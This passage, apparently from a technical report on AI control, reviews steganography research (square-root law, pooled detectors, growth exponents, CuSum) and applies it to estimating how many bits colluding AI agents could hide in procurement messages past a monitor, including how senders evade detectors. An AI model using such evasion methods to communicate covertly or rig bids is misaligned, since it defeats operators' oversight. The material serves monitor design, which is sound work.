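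Averaging the scores uses their size as well as their sign. The average rises by *r·p*, which equals B, so the sender can't make detection harder or easier for a monitor that only averages by changing how it divides B between *r* and *p*.

The third rule, the generalized likelihood-ratio test, compares two explanations of the whole set of scores. One is that all the covers are honest. The other is that a share *r* of them are filled to a share *p*, with *r* and *p* set to the values that fit the scores best. The statistic is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods:

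ℓ = ln [ L(scores; best r and p) / L(scores; r = 0, p = 0) ]

The monitor accuses the sender if ℓ is large. This test can detect both a slight shift in every score and a small cluster of high ones. But the monitor must know the exact distribution of honest scores, and the best *r* and *p* are hard to find because the likelihood can have several local peaks. Ker had to start from a coarse grid of values and refine from there, which took a lot of computing.

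### When spreading is safer

Against the likelihood-ratio test, the safest division depends on the size of the payload. Ker's formula for large *n* gives the average evidence the monitor gains per cover, here worked out for a spread of 0.01 and two degrees of freedom:

| Payload as a share of total capacity | Evidence per cover if spread over all covers (nats) | Evidence per cover if concentrated in full covers (nats) |
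|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.063 |
| 0.1% | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| 0.01% | 0.00003 | 0.00019 |

At 1%, spreading the payload gives the monitor more than four times as much evidence as concentrating it, but at 0.01% spreading gives only about a sixth as much. The two options are nearly equal at 0.1%, and Ker found no compromise that beat both, so the best choice switches directly from one to the other.

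This is because the two kinds of trace grow at different rates. Evidence from a slight shift rises with the square of the shift, so a spread payload that is ten times smaller leaves a hundred times less evidence. A concentrated payload that is ten times smaller leaves only about 16 to 21 times less, because the evidence from each full cover shrinks slowly as full covers become rarer (from about 6 nats to 4 and then 2 in the table). Heavy tails limit the evidence from a full cover, since honest covers also occasionally score 1. If they never did, one full cover would be enough to prove that a payload was hidden, and concentrating it would be a very poor strategy.

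The last row is the worrying one because a monitor needs roughly 16,000 covers to gather three nats of evidence about a 0.01% payload if the sender concentrates it, and roughly 100,000 if the sender spreads it.

A monitor that expected full covers could count the scores near 1. That would work well against a concentrated payload but be useless against any other, so a sender who knew about it would stop concentrating the payload. In the 2010 talk, Ker described the problem as a game with no "pure" solution: neither side has a fixed choice that stays best once the other can respond. Researchers had solved only a few special cases by then, and Ker listed the best embedding strategy and any good pooling strategy among the open questions.

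### Fourteen thousand photographs

Ker tested the rules on 14,000 photographs from a stock-photo CD, each 640 by 416 pixels and converted to greyscale. Ker hid data in them with least-significant-bit replacement, which overwrites the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness. Ker chose this old, weak method because good detectors for it already existed. Each picture could hold one bit per pixel, or about 266,000 bits.

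Even when pictures held as much hidden data as they could, a detector that caught only half of them would wrongly flag about two clean pictures in 10,000. To make fewer errors or find smaller payloads, the monitor had to combine evidence from several pictures. For each payload size and each way of dividing the payload among pictures, Ker drew a random set of pictures 1,000 times, hid random data in them and applied every pooling rule. This took tens of millions of embeddings and detections.

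| Payload as a share of total capacity | 10 pictures | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 4,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | poor | reliable | reliable | not tested |
| 0.3% | useless | poor | reliable | not tested |
| 0.1% | not tested | useless | poor | reliable |

The bottom row shows how much pooling can help detection. At a payload of 0.1%, or about 266 bits per picture on average, no rule did better than chance with 100 pictures, but detection was strong with 4,000.

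The table also fits the square-root law well. Detection is useless when the number of pictures, n, times the square of the payload share is about 0.0001, poor when this product is around 0.001, and reliable from 0.004 upwards. A square-root law predicts this pattern because the product stays constant when the payload share falls in proportion to 1/√n. However, nine combinations are far too few to measure the growth exponent.

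Averaging was generally the best rule at these sizes, but the gap between it and the likelihood-ratio test narrowed as the sets grew. Counting positives did very well when the sender spread the payload widely and badly otherwise, as the theory predicts. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which refines this count by also ranking the scores by size, did only slightly better. Ker also tried combining all the pictures into one montage and running the detector once, which worked a little less well than averaging.

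The lowest false-alarm rates in these results deserve some caution. Ker had 10,000 sets of clean pictures for each size, enough to observe a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand but not one in a million. For the rarer rates, Ker fitted theoretical curves to the scores and read the values off their tails, where small errors in the fit distort the estimates most.

### Why heavy tails slow the monitor down

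Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the scores have a finite variance, the noise in the average of n scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But when the score distribution has very heavy tails, a single extreme score can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones, and a longer record is more likely to contain such an extreme score.

For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the dividing line is at ν = 2. Below it the variance is infinite, and for ν between 1 and 2 the noise in the average shrinks only in proportion to

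1 / n^(1 − 1/ν)

The clean pictures in Ker's experiment had ν = 1.61, which makes the exponent 0.38. With 100 times as many pictures, the noise in the average would fall by a factor of 5.7 instead of 10, and the safe payload would grow as n^0.62, or about 17-fold instead of tenfold. The growth exponent γ is above 0.5 here only because the monitor averages heavy-tailed scores.

Heavy tails do even more harm to the false-alarm rate. Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% when its missed-detection rate is 50%, and the sender keeps the same payload share while the record becomes ten times as long. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-alarm rate drops to about one in ten trillion. Under Ker's formula with ν = 1.61, it falls only about fourfold. The false-alarm rates measured on the photographs dropped very fast once the sets were large enough, so the formula may be too pessimistic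 for real detectors, possibly because an estimate of how full a picture is cannot go far below 0% or above 100%, which limits its tails.

The likelihood-ratio test largely avoids the problem because it gives little weight to scores that covers without a payload might produce by chance. For a small payload spread over all covers, its evidence depends on ν only through the factor (ν + 1)/(ν + 3), which is 0.57 at ν = 1.61 and 0.60 at ν = 2. A monitor that averages scores could cap extreme ones first, but it would then overlook a payload concentrated in a few covers. Ker advised building detectors with tails as light as possible.

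### The capacity theorem of 2007

In 2007 Ker extended the square-root law from these three pooling rules to every pooling rule, for a total payload M divided among *n* covers that are alike. If M grows faster than √n, some pooled detector eventually detects the payload almost without error, however the sender divides it. If M grows more slowly than √n, spreading the payload equally across the covers eventually reduces every pooled detector to guessing.

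Counting positive scores is enough to show why the first half is true. With M measured in full covers, the division that disturbs the count least fills M covers completely, and even that adds about M/2 positives. The standard deviation of the count is √n/2, so any division of the hidden data raises the count by at least about M/√n standard deviations. If that ratio grows without limit, both error rates go to zero.

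The argument for the second half is the same as for a single record. Spreading the hidden data equally over n covers fills a fraction M/n of each. Each cover then contributes relative entropy proportional to (M/n)², so the total is proportional to M²/n, which goes to zero if M grows more slowly than √n.

The theorem fixes how fast the safe payload grows but barely constrains its size, because the lower and upper bounds on the constant in front of √n are orders of magnitude apart. For example, the argument just given can be applied to a million covers with Ker's typical scores, a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and 50% missed detections. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees that a payload that would fill about 13 covers is safe if the sender spreads it equally, while Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the monitor can detect one that would fill about 33,000. The proof doesn't determine whether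 payloads between those sizes are safe.

The theorem also describes only the long run. Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, study senders who hide a constant amount per image. These senders eventually become easier to catch as the number of images grows, as the square-root law implies, but at first a larger set makes them harder to catch. This early effect appears under a wide range of conditions, although the paper's model predicts that for some sources of images, very small sets make the sender easier to catch. Tests on a handful of messages are therefore a poor basis for extrapolating to thousands.

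### A simple formula for agents

Pooled detection also works on text. In *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*, Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015) attacked a system that researchers had considered secure for hiding messages in tweets. They trained a detector on many features of the wording, as image researchers do, and then added up the evidence for each user to identify those sending hidden messages. The method was effective when they tested it on a million tweets with hidden content.

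For AI agents, the average rule leads to a convenient formula. Measure scores in standard deviations of the honest score, so that each hidden bit adds the shift per bit, *s*. If the agents hide M bits in *n* messages, they raise the sum of all the scores by M·s. The noise in the sum is √n. The payload therefore shifts the monitor's pooled score by M·s/√n standard deviations. If the risk standard allows a shift of *z*, then

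safe payload = z · √n / s

For a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and a missed-detection rate of 50%, *z* is 3.09, the value that a random draw from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) exceeds about once in a thousand times.

With 100,000 messages and s = 0.5, the agents could hide about 1,950 bits (3.09 × √100,000 / 0.5), or one bit for every 51 messages. Picking a winner among four bidders takes two bits, so they could do this in about 975 rounds. With a hundred times as many messages, they could hide ten times as much, about 19,500 bits.

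The value of 0.5 for *s* is an assumption made for the sake of the example. It also matters more than anything else in the formula, as a table for 100,000 messages and 50% missed detections shows:

| Shift per bit, *s* | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14,700 bits | 19,500 bits | 27,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 1,470 bits | 1,950 bits | 2,700 bits |
| 2 | 370 bits | 490 bits | 670 bits |

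Making the false-alarm rate a thousand times stricter less than doubles the safe payload, while a tenfold error in *s* changes it tenfold. The missed-detection rate also has a modest effect. If the monitor must catch 90% of guilty senders instead of half, *z* rises to 4.37 and the payload in the example rises to nearly 2,800 bits.

The formula assumes that scores are independent from one message to the next, that their tails are light, that the monitor's baseline is right and that each extra bit moves a score as far as the first. It also assumes that the monitor only averages scores, which can make detection look harder than it is. If the agents put the 1,950 bits into 195 messages, ten bits in each, the score of each of those messages rises by five standard deviations. The average is no higher than before, so a monitor that relies on it still misses half of such senders. But a monitor that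 counted extreme scores would detect them at once. If honest scores follow a bell curve, only about three messages in 100,000 should score above four standard deviations, and now about 167 do.

An operator can run both tests with little loss of sensitivity. If each is allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.0005, their combined rate stays within 0.001. For the average, *z* then rises from 3.09 to 3.29, so the agents could hide about 6% more by spreading the payload thinly, but they could no longer concentrate it without being detected. The extra test is much less useful when scores are heavy-tailed, because honest messages also produce extreme scores. An operator should therefore check the tails of its own detector's scores before trusting a figure like 1,950 bits.

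### Learning how to pool

A monitor can do much better than any of these rules if it knows how the sender divided the payload. Cogranne, Sedighi and Fridrich (2017), in *Practical Strategies for Content-Adaptive Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, consider an omniscient Warden of this kind. Its best test is a matched filter, which gives each score a weight in proportion to the shift that the payload in that cover should cause. Covers without a payload get a weight of zero. With the shifts in standard deviations, as before, the distance between the curves for honest and guilty senders is

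√(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where sᵢ is the total shift in cover *i*.

Suppose the agents in the example put one bit in each of 1,950 messages. A monitor that could identify those messages could ignore the other 98,050, and the payload would stand out by 22 standard deviations instead of 3.09. A monitor of AI agents would rarely have this information, but the calculation shows how much a leaked key or an easily guessed convention would help it.

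Without that knowledge, a monitor can try to learn a pooling rule from examples. In *Optimizing pooling function for pooled steganalysis*, Pevný and Nikolaev (2015) used machine learning to find the best way to combine a detector's scores, and the learned rules outperformed earlier ones. However, they trained each rule for one particular way of dividing the payload. Earlier work had found that the plain average was the best choice for a monitor that does not know the division. In *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019) asked whether such a monitor can do better.

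The monitor's training examples covered six ways to divide a payload among a set of images. The sender filled as few images as possible in the first, spread the payload evenly over all of them in the second, and spread it evenly over half in the third. The other three adjusted the amount to the content of each image. The sender used J-UNIWARD to hide an average of 0.1 bit per JPEG coefficient in sets of 2 to 200 images. The monitor converted each set's scores into a smoothed 100-point histogram, so that sets of different sizes had the same format, and a standard classifier learned which histograms indicated a payload.

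Averaged over the six divisions, the learned rule had an error rate about 2 percentage points lower than taking the average or the maximum score. It came within 0.8 points of rules trained separately for each division, and did better than them on two of the six. The best possible rule for a division would do at least as well there as a general rule, so the specialized rules were evidently not the best possible, and an ideal monitor might gain more than 0.8 points from knowing the division in advance.

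In this experiment, the payload was easiest to detect when it filled as few images as possible, the opposite of Ker's result for larger payloads. The hiding method probably explains much of the difference. J-UNIWARD uses the smoother areas of an image only when the busy parts aren't enough, so one full image is much more conspicuous than ten images that are each a tenth full. Under Ker's shift hypothesis, both would raise the total score by the same amount. Once the sets reached 100 images, the monitor had almost no trouble detecting even the hardest-to-detect division of the payload. However, at 0.1 bit per coefficient, each image carried about 26,000 bits, which is an enormous payload for bidding agents.

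Zakaria and colleagues trained and tested their rules on sets of a fixed size and a fixed average payload. In real monitoring, the payload size is unknown, and the number of messages to judge often is too. Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025), in *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, address this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which can take in a list of any length. They gave it the scores an ordinary detector gave each cover and trained it to handle any number of covers and any payload size. It detected payloads more accurately than earlier pooling rules.

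Such a rule appeals to operators mainly because it can judge an agent with fifty messages and an agent with five thousand without separate training for each. Its greater accuracy has less effect on the estimate of what agents could hide. On the bell-curve model, lowering a monitor's average error from 20% to 18%, about the gain that Zakaria and colleagues measured, reduces the safe payload by roughly 8%. A better detector for single messages can reduce it far more, because doubling *s* halves the safe payload.

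## Measuring growth when the sender picks the safest messages

The simple formula for agents assumes that a hidden bit moves the monitor's score by the same amount in every message, but some real covers barely change a detector's score even when they are full. If a sender can find these covers, its safe payload grows faster than the square-root law predicts, at least over the range that researchers have tested. The growth rate depends on how common such covers are, so researchers have to measure the growth exponent, γ, instead of assuming that it is 0.5.

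### Covers that barely change the score

Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2021), in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, drew "response curves" showing how a detector's score for an individual image changed with the size of the hidden payload. They hid each size of payload 100 times with different keys and averaged the scores. Images with smooth content had steep curves. Others had flat curves, so a sender could fill them without changing the score. One image's curve was flat at first and then bent sharply upwards, probably because the payload had outgrown an area of complex detail and spilled into plainer parts.

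An image with a flat curve may get a high detector score whether or not it carries a payload, so the monitor has to expect such scores from honest senders too.

The payload in such an image may still leave a trace that a better detector would pick up. γ can therefore exceed 0.5 without contradicting Ker's 2007 theorem, because the monitor may not have a pooled detector that would eventually catch the sender. The theorem also applies only to covers that are alike. Ker's 2017 proof for hiding methods that adapt to image content assumes that there is no sizeable supply of pixels that can be changed almost undetectably. Dworetzky and Fridrich consider this assumption reasonable for pixels but not for a detector's scores of whole images.

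A sender can't normally run the monitor's detector, but it can train one of its own. Yousfi and colleagues found that three neural networks with very different designs had broadly similar response curves for the same images, so a sender can learn something about a detector it has never used.

In these studies, the sender takes images at random and decides only how much to hide in each. Yousfi and colleagues explain that a monitor could detect the change in the mix of images if the sender chose them. AI agents write their own cover messages, so they might write more of whatever kind hides information best. An operator can watch for this, for example by checking whether an agent's messages are longer and less standardised than its task requires.

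### Two senders that consult a detector

Dworetzky and Fridrich studied two ways of using response curves to divide a payload among covers. An equalising sender (their "shift-limited sender") puts enough in each cover to move its expected score by the same small step. Covers with steep curves therefore get very little, and the sender completely fills any cover whose score would move less than the step even when full. A greedy sender ranks the covers by how far their scores would move if they were full, then fills them one by one, starting with the least responsive, until the payload is hidden. It leaves the rest empty.

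The greedy sender is the riskier of the two, and Dworetzky and Fridrich included it mainly because its growth exponent is easy to derive. Filling a cover shifts its score, and this shift is measured in standard deviations of the score's noise. Let F(x) be the share of covers whose squared shift is below x, and suppose that F(x) grows in proportion to x^b near zero. A smaller b means that more covers can be filled with almost no shift in their score.

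If the greedy sender fills *k* covers out of *n*, the squared distance between the honest and guilty curves is the sum of the *k* smallest squared shifts. To keep the risk constant, the sender has to hold this sum at a fixed limit. For a large set, the sum is about

n · ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 0 to k/n

where F⁻¹(u) is the squared shift that a share *u* of the covers stay below. It grows as u^(1/b), so the sum grows as n · (k/n)^(1 + 1/b). Holding that constant and solving for *k* gives

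k ∝ n^γ, with γ = 1/(1 + b)

Suppose that filling a cover shifts its score by anything from zero to one standard deviation, with all values equally likely. The share of covers with a squared shift below x is then √x, so b is 0.5 and γ is 2/3. At an average error of 0.2, the greedy sender can fill about 204 covers out of 1,000, or about 816 out of 8,000. Eight times as many covers allow four times the payload, compared with 2.8 times under the square-root law. The larger set helps because the sender can use only the flattest 10% of the covers instead of the flattest 20%.

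The exponent approaches 1 as b approaches 0 and equals 0.5 when b is 1. If b were above 1, flat covers would be so rare that the greedy sender would do better to spread its payload evenly.

### Exponents with a shared detector

To measure γ, Dworetzky and Fridrich randomly divided 75,000 greyscale photographs from the ALASKA II collection into three equal parts. They trained detectors on two parts and measured the safe payload on the third. They hid messages with HILL, which adapts its changes to the content of each image. Three of the detectors, SRNet, B4 and Xu2, were convolutional neural networks, a type widely used to classify images. The fourth, SRM, was a weaker classifier based on a fixed set of image statistics.

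For each set size, doubling from 16 to 4,096 images, Dworetzky and Fridrich drew 500 random sets and searched for the payload that kept the monitor's average error at 0.2. The slope of a line through these payloads on logarithmic axes gives γ. To save computing time, they simulated the scores from each image's measured response curve instead of embedding every payload. An earlier study had found that this shortcut gave essentially the same growth.

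Against the equalising sender, the monitor averaged its scores, which is close to the best rule when all the shifts are equal. Against the greedy sender, it weighted the scores and was given the exact amount each image might contain. A real monitor would have to estimate these amounts, but this may not reduce its accuracy much. When Yousfi and colleagues made the monitor estimate them, its accuracy hardly changed, although it was still given the sender's strategy and average payload. Zakaria and colleagues left open how well a learned pooling rule would work against a strategy that was not in its training data.

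When both sides used the same detector, all the exponents were well above 0.5:

| Shared detector | b | Predicted γ, greedy sender | Measured γ, greedy sender | Measured γ, equalising sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 0.472 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| SRNet | 0.386 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| B4 | 0.419 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Xu2 | 0.326 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

(For the equalising sender with SRM, Dworetzky and Fridrich's plots give 0.77 and their text gives 0.79.)

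The theorem predicts every exponent for the greedy sender to within 0.05. Its predictions are 0.07 to 0.12 too low for the equalising sender, which it was not meant to describe, but it correctly predicts that the SRM detector has the lowest exponent and Xu2 the highest.

*Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation* (Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich, 2024) had already reported an exponent of about 0.85 for sets of up to 16,000 photographs from the same collection. The fitted value of b was about 0.22, for which the theorem predicts an exponent of 0.82. The later values of b are much higher, from 0.33 to 0.47, so b depends on the detector and the hiding method as well as the collection of covers. An operator would have to measure it for its own monitor.

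The amount a sender can hide depends on the constant in front of n^γ as well as the exponent, so a low exponent doesn't necessarily mean the sender can hide less. SRM had the lowest exponent of the four shared detectors for both senders. But SRM is worse at detecting payloads than SRNet, so the equalising sender could hide about three times as much when both sides used SRM as when both used SRNet.

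### Exponents with different detectors

A greedy sender fills the *k* covers that its own detector ranks as least responsive. If the monitor uses another detector, some of those covers will rank higher on the monitor's list. Dworetzky and Fridrich model this by scattering them evenly over the bottom k · n^θ places on that list instead of the bottom *k*. The mismatch, θ, is zero if the two rankings agree, and the exponent becomes

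γ = (1 − θ)/(1 + b)

With 4,096 covers and θ = 0.25, n^θ is 8. The 100 covers that the sender considers flattest are then scattered among the monitor's 800 flattest. If b is 0.4, γ falls from 0.71 to 0.54.

The next table gives the measured exponents for every pair of detectors. The first number in each cell is for the equalising sender and the second is for the greedy sender.

| Monitor's detector | Sender uses SRM | Sender uses SRNet | Sender uses B4 | Sender uses Xu2 |
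|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRM | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.70 |
| SRNet | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| B4 | 0.65 / 0.24 | 0.80 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.73 |
| Xu2 | 0.66 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.85 / 0.74 |

The greedy sender did worse in all twelve mismatched pairs, even when its detector was better than the monitor's. Its lowest exponent, 0.13, came when it used SRM against a monitor using Xu2. At that exponent, going from 16 to 4,096 images only doubles the safe payload. The sender was filling images that registered as flat on a poor detector but not on a good one.

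The equalising sender was much more robust. Its exponent fell substantially in five of the twelve pairs, to between 0.50 and 0.66. In those pairs, the sender relied on SRM against a neural network, or on B4 or Xu2 against SRNet. In the other seven, including every pair where the sender used SRNet, the exponent changed by 0.04 or less and sometimes rose. Dworetzky and Fridrich's conclusion that a mismatch generally lowers the exponent is therefore broader than the table supports for this sender.

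Estimates of θ correctly showed which mismatches would hurt the greedy sender most and least, but they predict the size of the loss poorly. With Xu2's b, an exponent of 0.13 would require a θ of about 0.83. Dworetzky and Fridrich's chart of the estimates ends at 0.6, which would give an exponent of 0.30.

Yousfi and colleagues had earlier found that a monitor gained only a little by switching detectors. But they used sets of at most 256 images, and a difference in exponents has more effect in larger sets. An exponent of 0.79 allows about 1.5 times as much growth as one of 0.65 between 16 and 256 images, and about 2.2 times as much between 16 and 4,096 images.

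### What a higher exponent does to an estimate

If the constants are equal, 4,096 covers allow 64 times the payload of a single cover at γ = 0.5, and about 780 times at γ = 0.8. In practice the constants will differ, so it is safer to measure the payload at one record length and use γ only to extrapolate to other lengths. Suppose an operator finds that its agents could safely hide 195 bits in 1,000 messages. For 100,000 messages, an exponent of 0.5 gives 1,950 bits and an exponent of 0.8 gives about 7,800. The four bidding agents could fix 975 rounds at the lower exponent and about 3,900 at the higher one.

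Extending the estimate much further would be guesswork. With mismatched detectors, the measured payloads deviate from a straight line at the largest sets. Dworetzky and Fridrich describe the equalising sender's fast growth as robust only up to about 1,000 images. The largest sets also overlapped heavily, because each contained about a sixth of the 25,000 images available.

A more basic difficulty is that the exponent depends on the flattest covers, and a sample of 25,000 images contains few of them. If filling any cover moves the score at least slightly, a sender with a long enough record will eventually run out of covers flat enough to fill and have to put a small payload in each cover instead. If small payloads move the scores in proportion to their size, growth will then fall back to √n. The exponent could therefore be 0.8 at 4,000 covers and 0.5 at ten million.

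All of these exponents come from images, and nobody has shown that they hold for much larger sets or for text. Dworetzky and Fridrich planned to test JPEG files and more photo collections, but their group's list of papers, Binghamton University's *Publications*, includes no later study of how the safe payload grows.

Images can also hold far more hidden data than text messages. A 256-by-256-pixel photograph, the size Yousfi and colleagues used, can hold up to about 104,000 bits with a method like HILL. That is about 500 times what the four bidding agents need for a hundred rounds, so if they can attach one photograph with a flat response curve, the growth exponent hardly matters. Agents that can send only text would need many flat messages. Long, loosely worded summaries are probably flatter than purchase orders in a fixed format, but no one knows how common flat messages are in an agent's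 output. An operator could find out by putting known test payloads into a sample of honest messages and measuring how the shifts are distributed near zero.

Until someone makes that measurement, a cautious estimate for agents should include a case with γ = 0.8 alongside the one with γ = 0.5. It would be wrong to present 0.8 as the expected value for text.

### Why the monitor's detector should be secret and different

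Dworetzky and Fridrich advise the monitor to keep its detector as secret as possible and to make it different from the sender's. A sender that obtains the monitor's detector can reach an exponent of around 0.8 or more. A sender that knows only that the monitor uses a neural network can still train one of its own, which gave the equalising sender an exponent of at least 0.64 in the experiments.

The monitor needs a detector that responds to covers the sender considers flat, and a weak detector may not do this even if it differs from the sender's. An operator that replaced SRNet with SRM would have a different detector from most senders, but it would allow larger payloads. SRNet apparently responded to covers that were flat for B4 and Xu2, but the reverse was not true. An operator could also combine several detectors, so that a cover would have to be flat for all of them, although these experiments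 did not test this.

Dworetzky and Fridrich report that when the sender and the monitor share a detector and the monitor adds up weighted scores, each side has a fixed strategy that it cannot improve on, unlike in the game that Ker described. They leave to future work the more realistic game, in which neither side knows the other's methods.

The sender and the monitor could easily end up sharing a detector by accident if they are copies of one language model. Suppose an operator asks a copy of the agents' model to rate each message for signs of hidden information. An agent could ask itself the same question before sending anything, without stealing the detector. If its ratings ranked messages in the same order as the monitor's, θ would be zero.

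Training the sender's and monitor's models on different data might not make them differ much. Yousfi and colleagues gave the sender and the monitor the same type of neural network, trained on different photographs, and had the monitor estimate how much the sender had hidden in each image. For the equalising sender, the estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in the true amounts. The two networks evidently produced very similar ratings of how safe each image was to fill. This is only indirect evidence about language models, but it suggests that a monitor would gain little from retraining the same model on other examples.

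The comparison has limits because an agent with a copy of the monitor's model may not be able to reproduce its ratings. A rating also depends on the monitor's instructions and on the honest messages it uses for comparison, and the agent may know neither. If the operator scores messages with a separate classifier trained on the operator's own logs, running on the same model does not by itself let the agents reproduce the scores. The risk is greatest when the monitor is the agents' own model with a prompt they could easily guess.

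The operator could still use a copy of the agents' model to predict which messages an agent would consider safe, and then score those messages with a different detector that the agent can't consult. The first step follows Yousfi and colleagues' recommendation that the monitor use a detector as close as possible to the sender's to estimate where the payload is.

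## Allowing for monitoring with no fixed end

The formulas so far give a safe payload only if the number of covers, *n*, is known in advance. On a procurement platform *n* is not fixed, because the monitor's records keep growing as the agents bid. Ker recognised this problem in 2006 but left it to future work, because tests that can stop at any moment follow a rather different theory.

When monitoring has no fixed end, a sender doesn't know how long the record will become, so it can't tell how thinly to spread the payload. A monitor that repeats its test after every message will eventually flag every agent, including the honest ones.

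### A sender who does not know how long the record will be

When the length is known, the sender does best to use all of it, even though a longer transmission gives the warden more to observe. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2017) proved this for hidden radio signals.

For agents, let rᵢ be the average number of bits hidden in message *i*. Against a monitor that knows the rates and uses a matched filter, the distance between the honest and guilty curves is

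s · √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

If the risk standard allows a distance of *z*, the sum of the squared rates can be at most (z/s)². When *n* is known, equal rates give the largest total, z·√n/s.

With no known end, the same limit has to hold for an infinite sum. A constant rate eventually breaks it, and so does a rate that falls as 1/√i, though very slowly, because the squares 1/i add up to about ln n. Dividing by a logarithm is enough to fix this. At a rate proportional to 1/(√i · ln i), starting from i = 2 because ln 1 is zero, the squares add up to about 2.11 however long the record becomes. The payload is then proportional to the sum of the rates, which for large *n* is about

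2 · √n / ln n

No other schedule can keep the payload growing in proportion to √n forever. If the squared rates have a finite sum, then for any small ε, the squared rates after some message *m* add up to at most ε². The messages after *m* can carry at most ε·√n bits in total, and those up to *m* carry a fixed number of bits, which becomes negligible compared with √n as n grows. The payload therefore eventually falls below any fixed multiple of √n.

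*Steganographic strategies for a square distortion function* (Ker, 2008) was the first study of hiding in an endless stream, and it reached the same conclusion. Assuming that detectability rises with the square of the number of changes, Ker found that an endless stream has a strictly lower capacity than a fixed batch in the long run. Ker also found that no strategy is best, because a continuum of strategies approaches an optimum that none of them reaches. This is because dividing 1/√i by any power of ln i above ½ keeps the sum of squares finite, and powers closer to ½ eventually allow more hidden information, but a power of exactly ½ makes the sum infinite.

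The logarithm can greatly reduce how much a sender can hide. In the example with s = 0.5 and z = 3.09, a sender who knows that the record will have 100,000 messages can hide about 1,950 bits, while one who follows the 1/(√i · ln i) schedule hides about 310. At ten million messages, the figures are 19,500 and about 2,000. The schedule is wasteful at the start because it uses half of the risk allowance on the first message. A sender who skips the first thousand steps of the schedule hides about 940 bits in 100,000 messages and 7,300 in ten million.

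An operator shouldn't count on this handicap, because agents can often estimate how long they will work from the length of a contract or the number of tenders in a year. A rough estimate is enough, since a sender who plans for a record four times the true length still hides half as much information as one who knows the length exactly.

*Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) also considers monitoring with no fixed end. One party secretly probes a channel to learn when its state changes, while an adversary watches for the probing. An earlier radio scheme used a signal whose power kept falling over time, but Lo and Bloch found that a constant probability of probing works, because the task's expected duration serves as an effective length. An agent whose job will finish at some point is in much the same position. It is therefore safer to use the known-length formula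 to estimate what a monitor could have missed, with *n* as the number of messages so far.

### A test that runs after every message

In most studies of hidden radio signals, the warden collects a complete record and then decides. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *LPD Communication* ("low probability of detection"), object that a real warden doesn't know when the sender will start and has no reason to wait for the end. It can decide again each time a new observation arrives. But if it keeps doing so, random noise will eventually trigger a false alarm, even if nobody sends anything.

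The false-alarm rate α therefore stops being useful, since over an unlimited period it would be 1. We instead use the false-alarm interval, G, which is the average number of honest messages between false alarms. If a fleet of agents sends 10,000 messages a day, G = 1,000,000 means one false alarm every hundred days on average. Likewise, the monitor now catches a sender after a delay instead of missing it outright, and we measure that delay in messages from the moment hiding begins.

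The simplest such monitor, called a Shewhart test, scores each message separately and raises an alarm if any score passes a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve and G = 1,000,000, that threshold is about 4.75 standard deviations. An agent that hides one bit in every message, at s = 0.5, will leak 95,000 bits on average before the alarm.

The cumulative sum test, or CuSum, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, does far better because it carries evidence forward from one message to the next. It has three steps:

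1. For each new message xᵢ, the monitor calculates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, Yᵢ = ln[P₁(xᵢ)/P₀(xᵢ)]. Positive values point to a payload.
2. The monitor adds Yᵢ to a running sum and resets the sum to zero if it has become negative: Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Yᵢ).
3. If the sum reaches a threshold *h*, the monitor raises an alarm, looks into it and starts again from zero.

For honest messages, Yᵢ is negative on average, so the sum keeps dropping back to zero. Once the agent starts hiding information, Yᵢ becomes positive on average and the sum tends to climb. Suppose the payload shifts scores enough to give D = 0.01 nats per message. The sum drifts down by 0.01 per honest message and up by 0.01 per message with a payload, while chance moves it by about 0.14 either way on each message. Any single step is almost all noise, but the drift becomes clear after a thousand messages.

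The reset lets the monitor work without knowing when an agent might start hiding information. Without it, a year of honest work would make the sum strongly negative, and an agent could then hide information undetected while the sum climbed back to zero. The reset makes the sum at any moment equal the largest total over all stretches of messages ending at that moment (or zero, if every total is negative), so the monitor in effect tests every possible starting date at once.

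A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and a longer delay. Gary Lorden worked out the exchange rate in 1971 for a change of fixed size. As G grows, the shortest possible delay approaches

ln G / D

This is the average delay in the worst case, when the running sum is at zero as the hiding begins. The formula looks good for the monitor, because making false alarms a thousand times rarer, from one in a million messages to one in a billion, lengthens the delay by only half. George Moustakides later proved that CuSum achieves the shortest possible delay for a given G if the monitor knows both distributions.

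### A sender who knows how often the alarm goes off

Lorden's formula assumes that the size of the change has nothing to do with G. A sender who knows or can guess G has every reason to make the change smaller when the monitor is more cautious. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out what happens then. They modelled the evidence as a continuous random motion with a slight drift, for which exact formulas exist:

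G = (eʰ − h − 1) / D

delay = (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / D

Here D is the relative entropy per unit of time, or per message for agents. The monitor chooses *h* to get the desired G, and the second formula then gives the delay.

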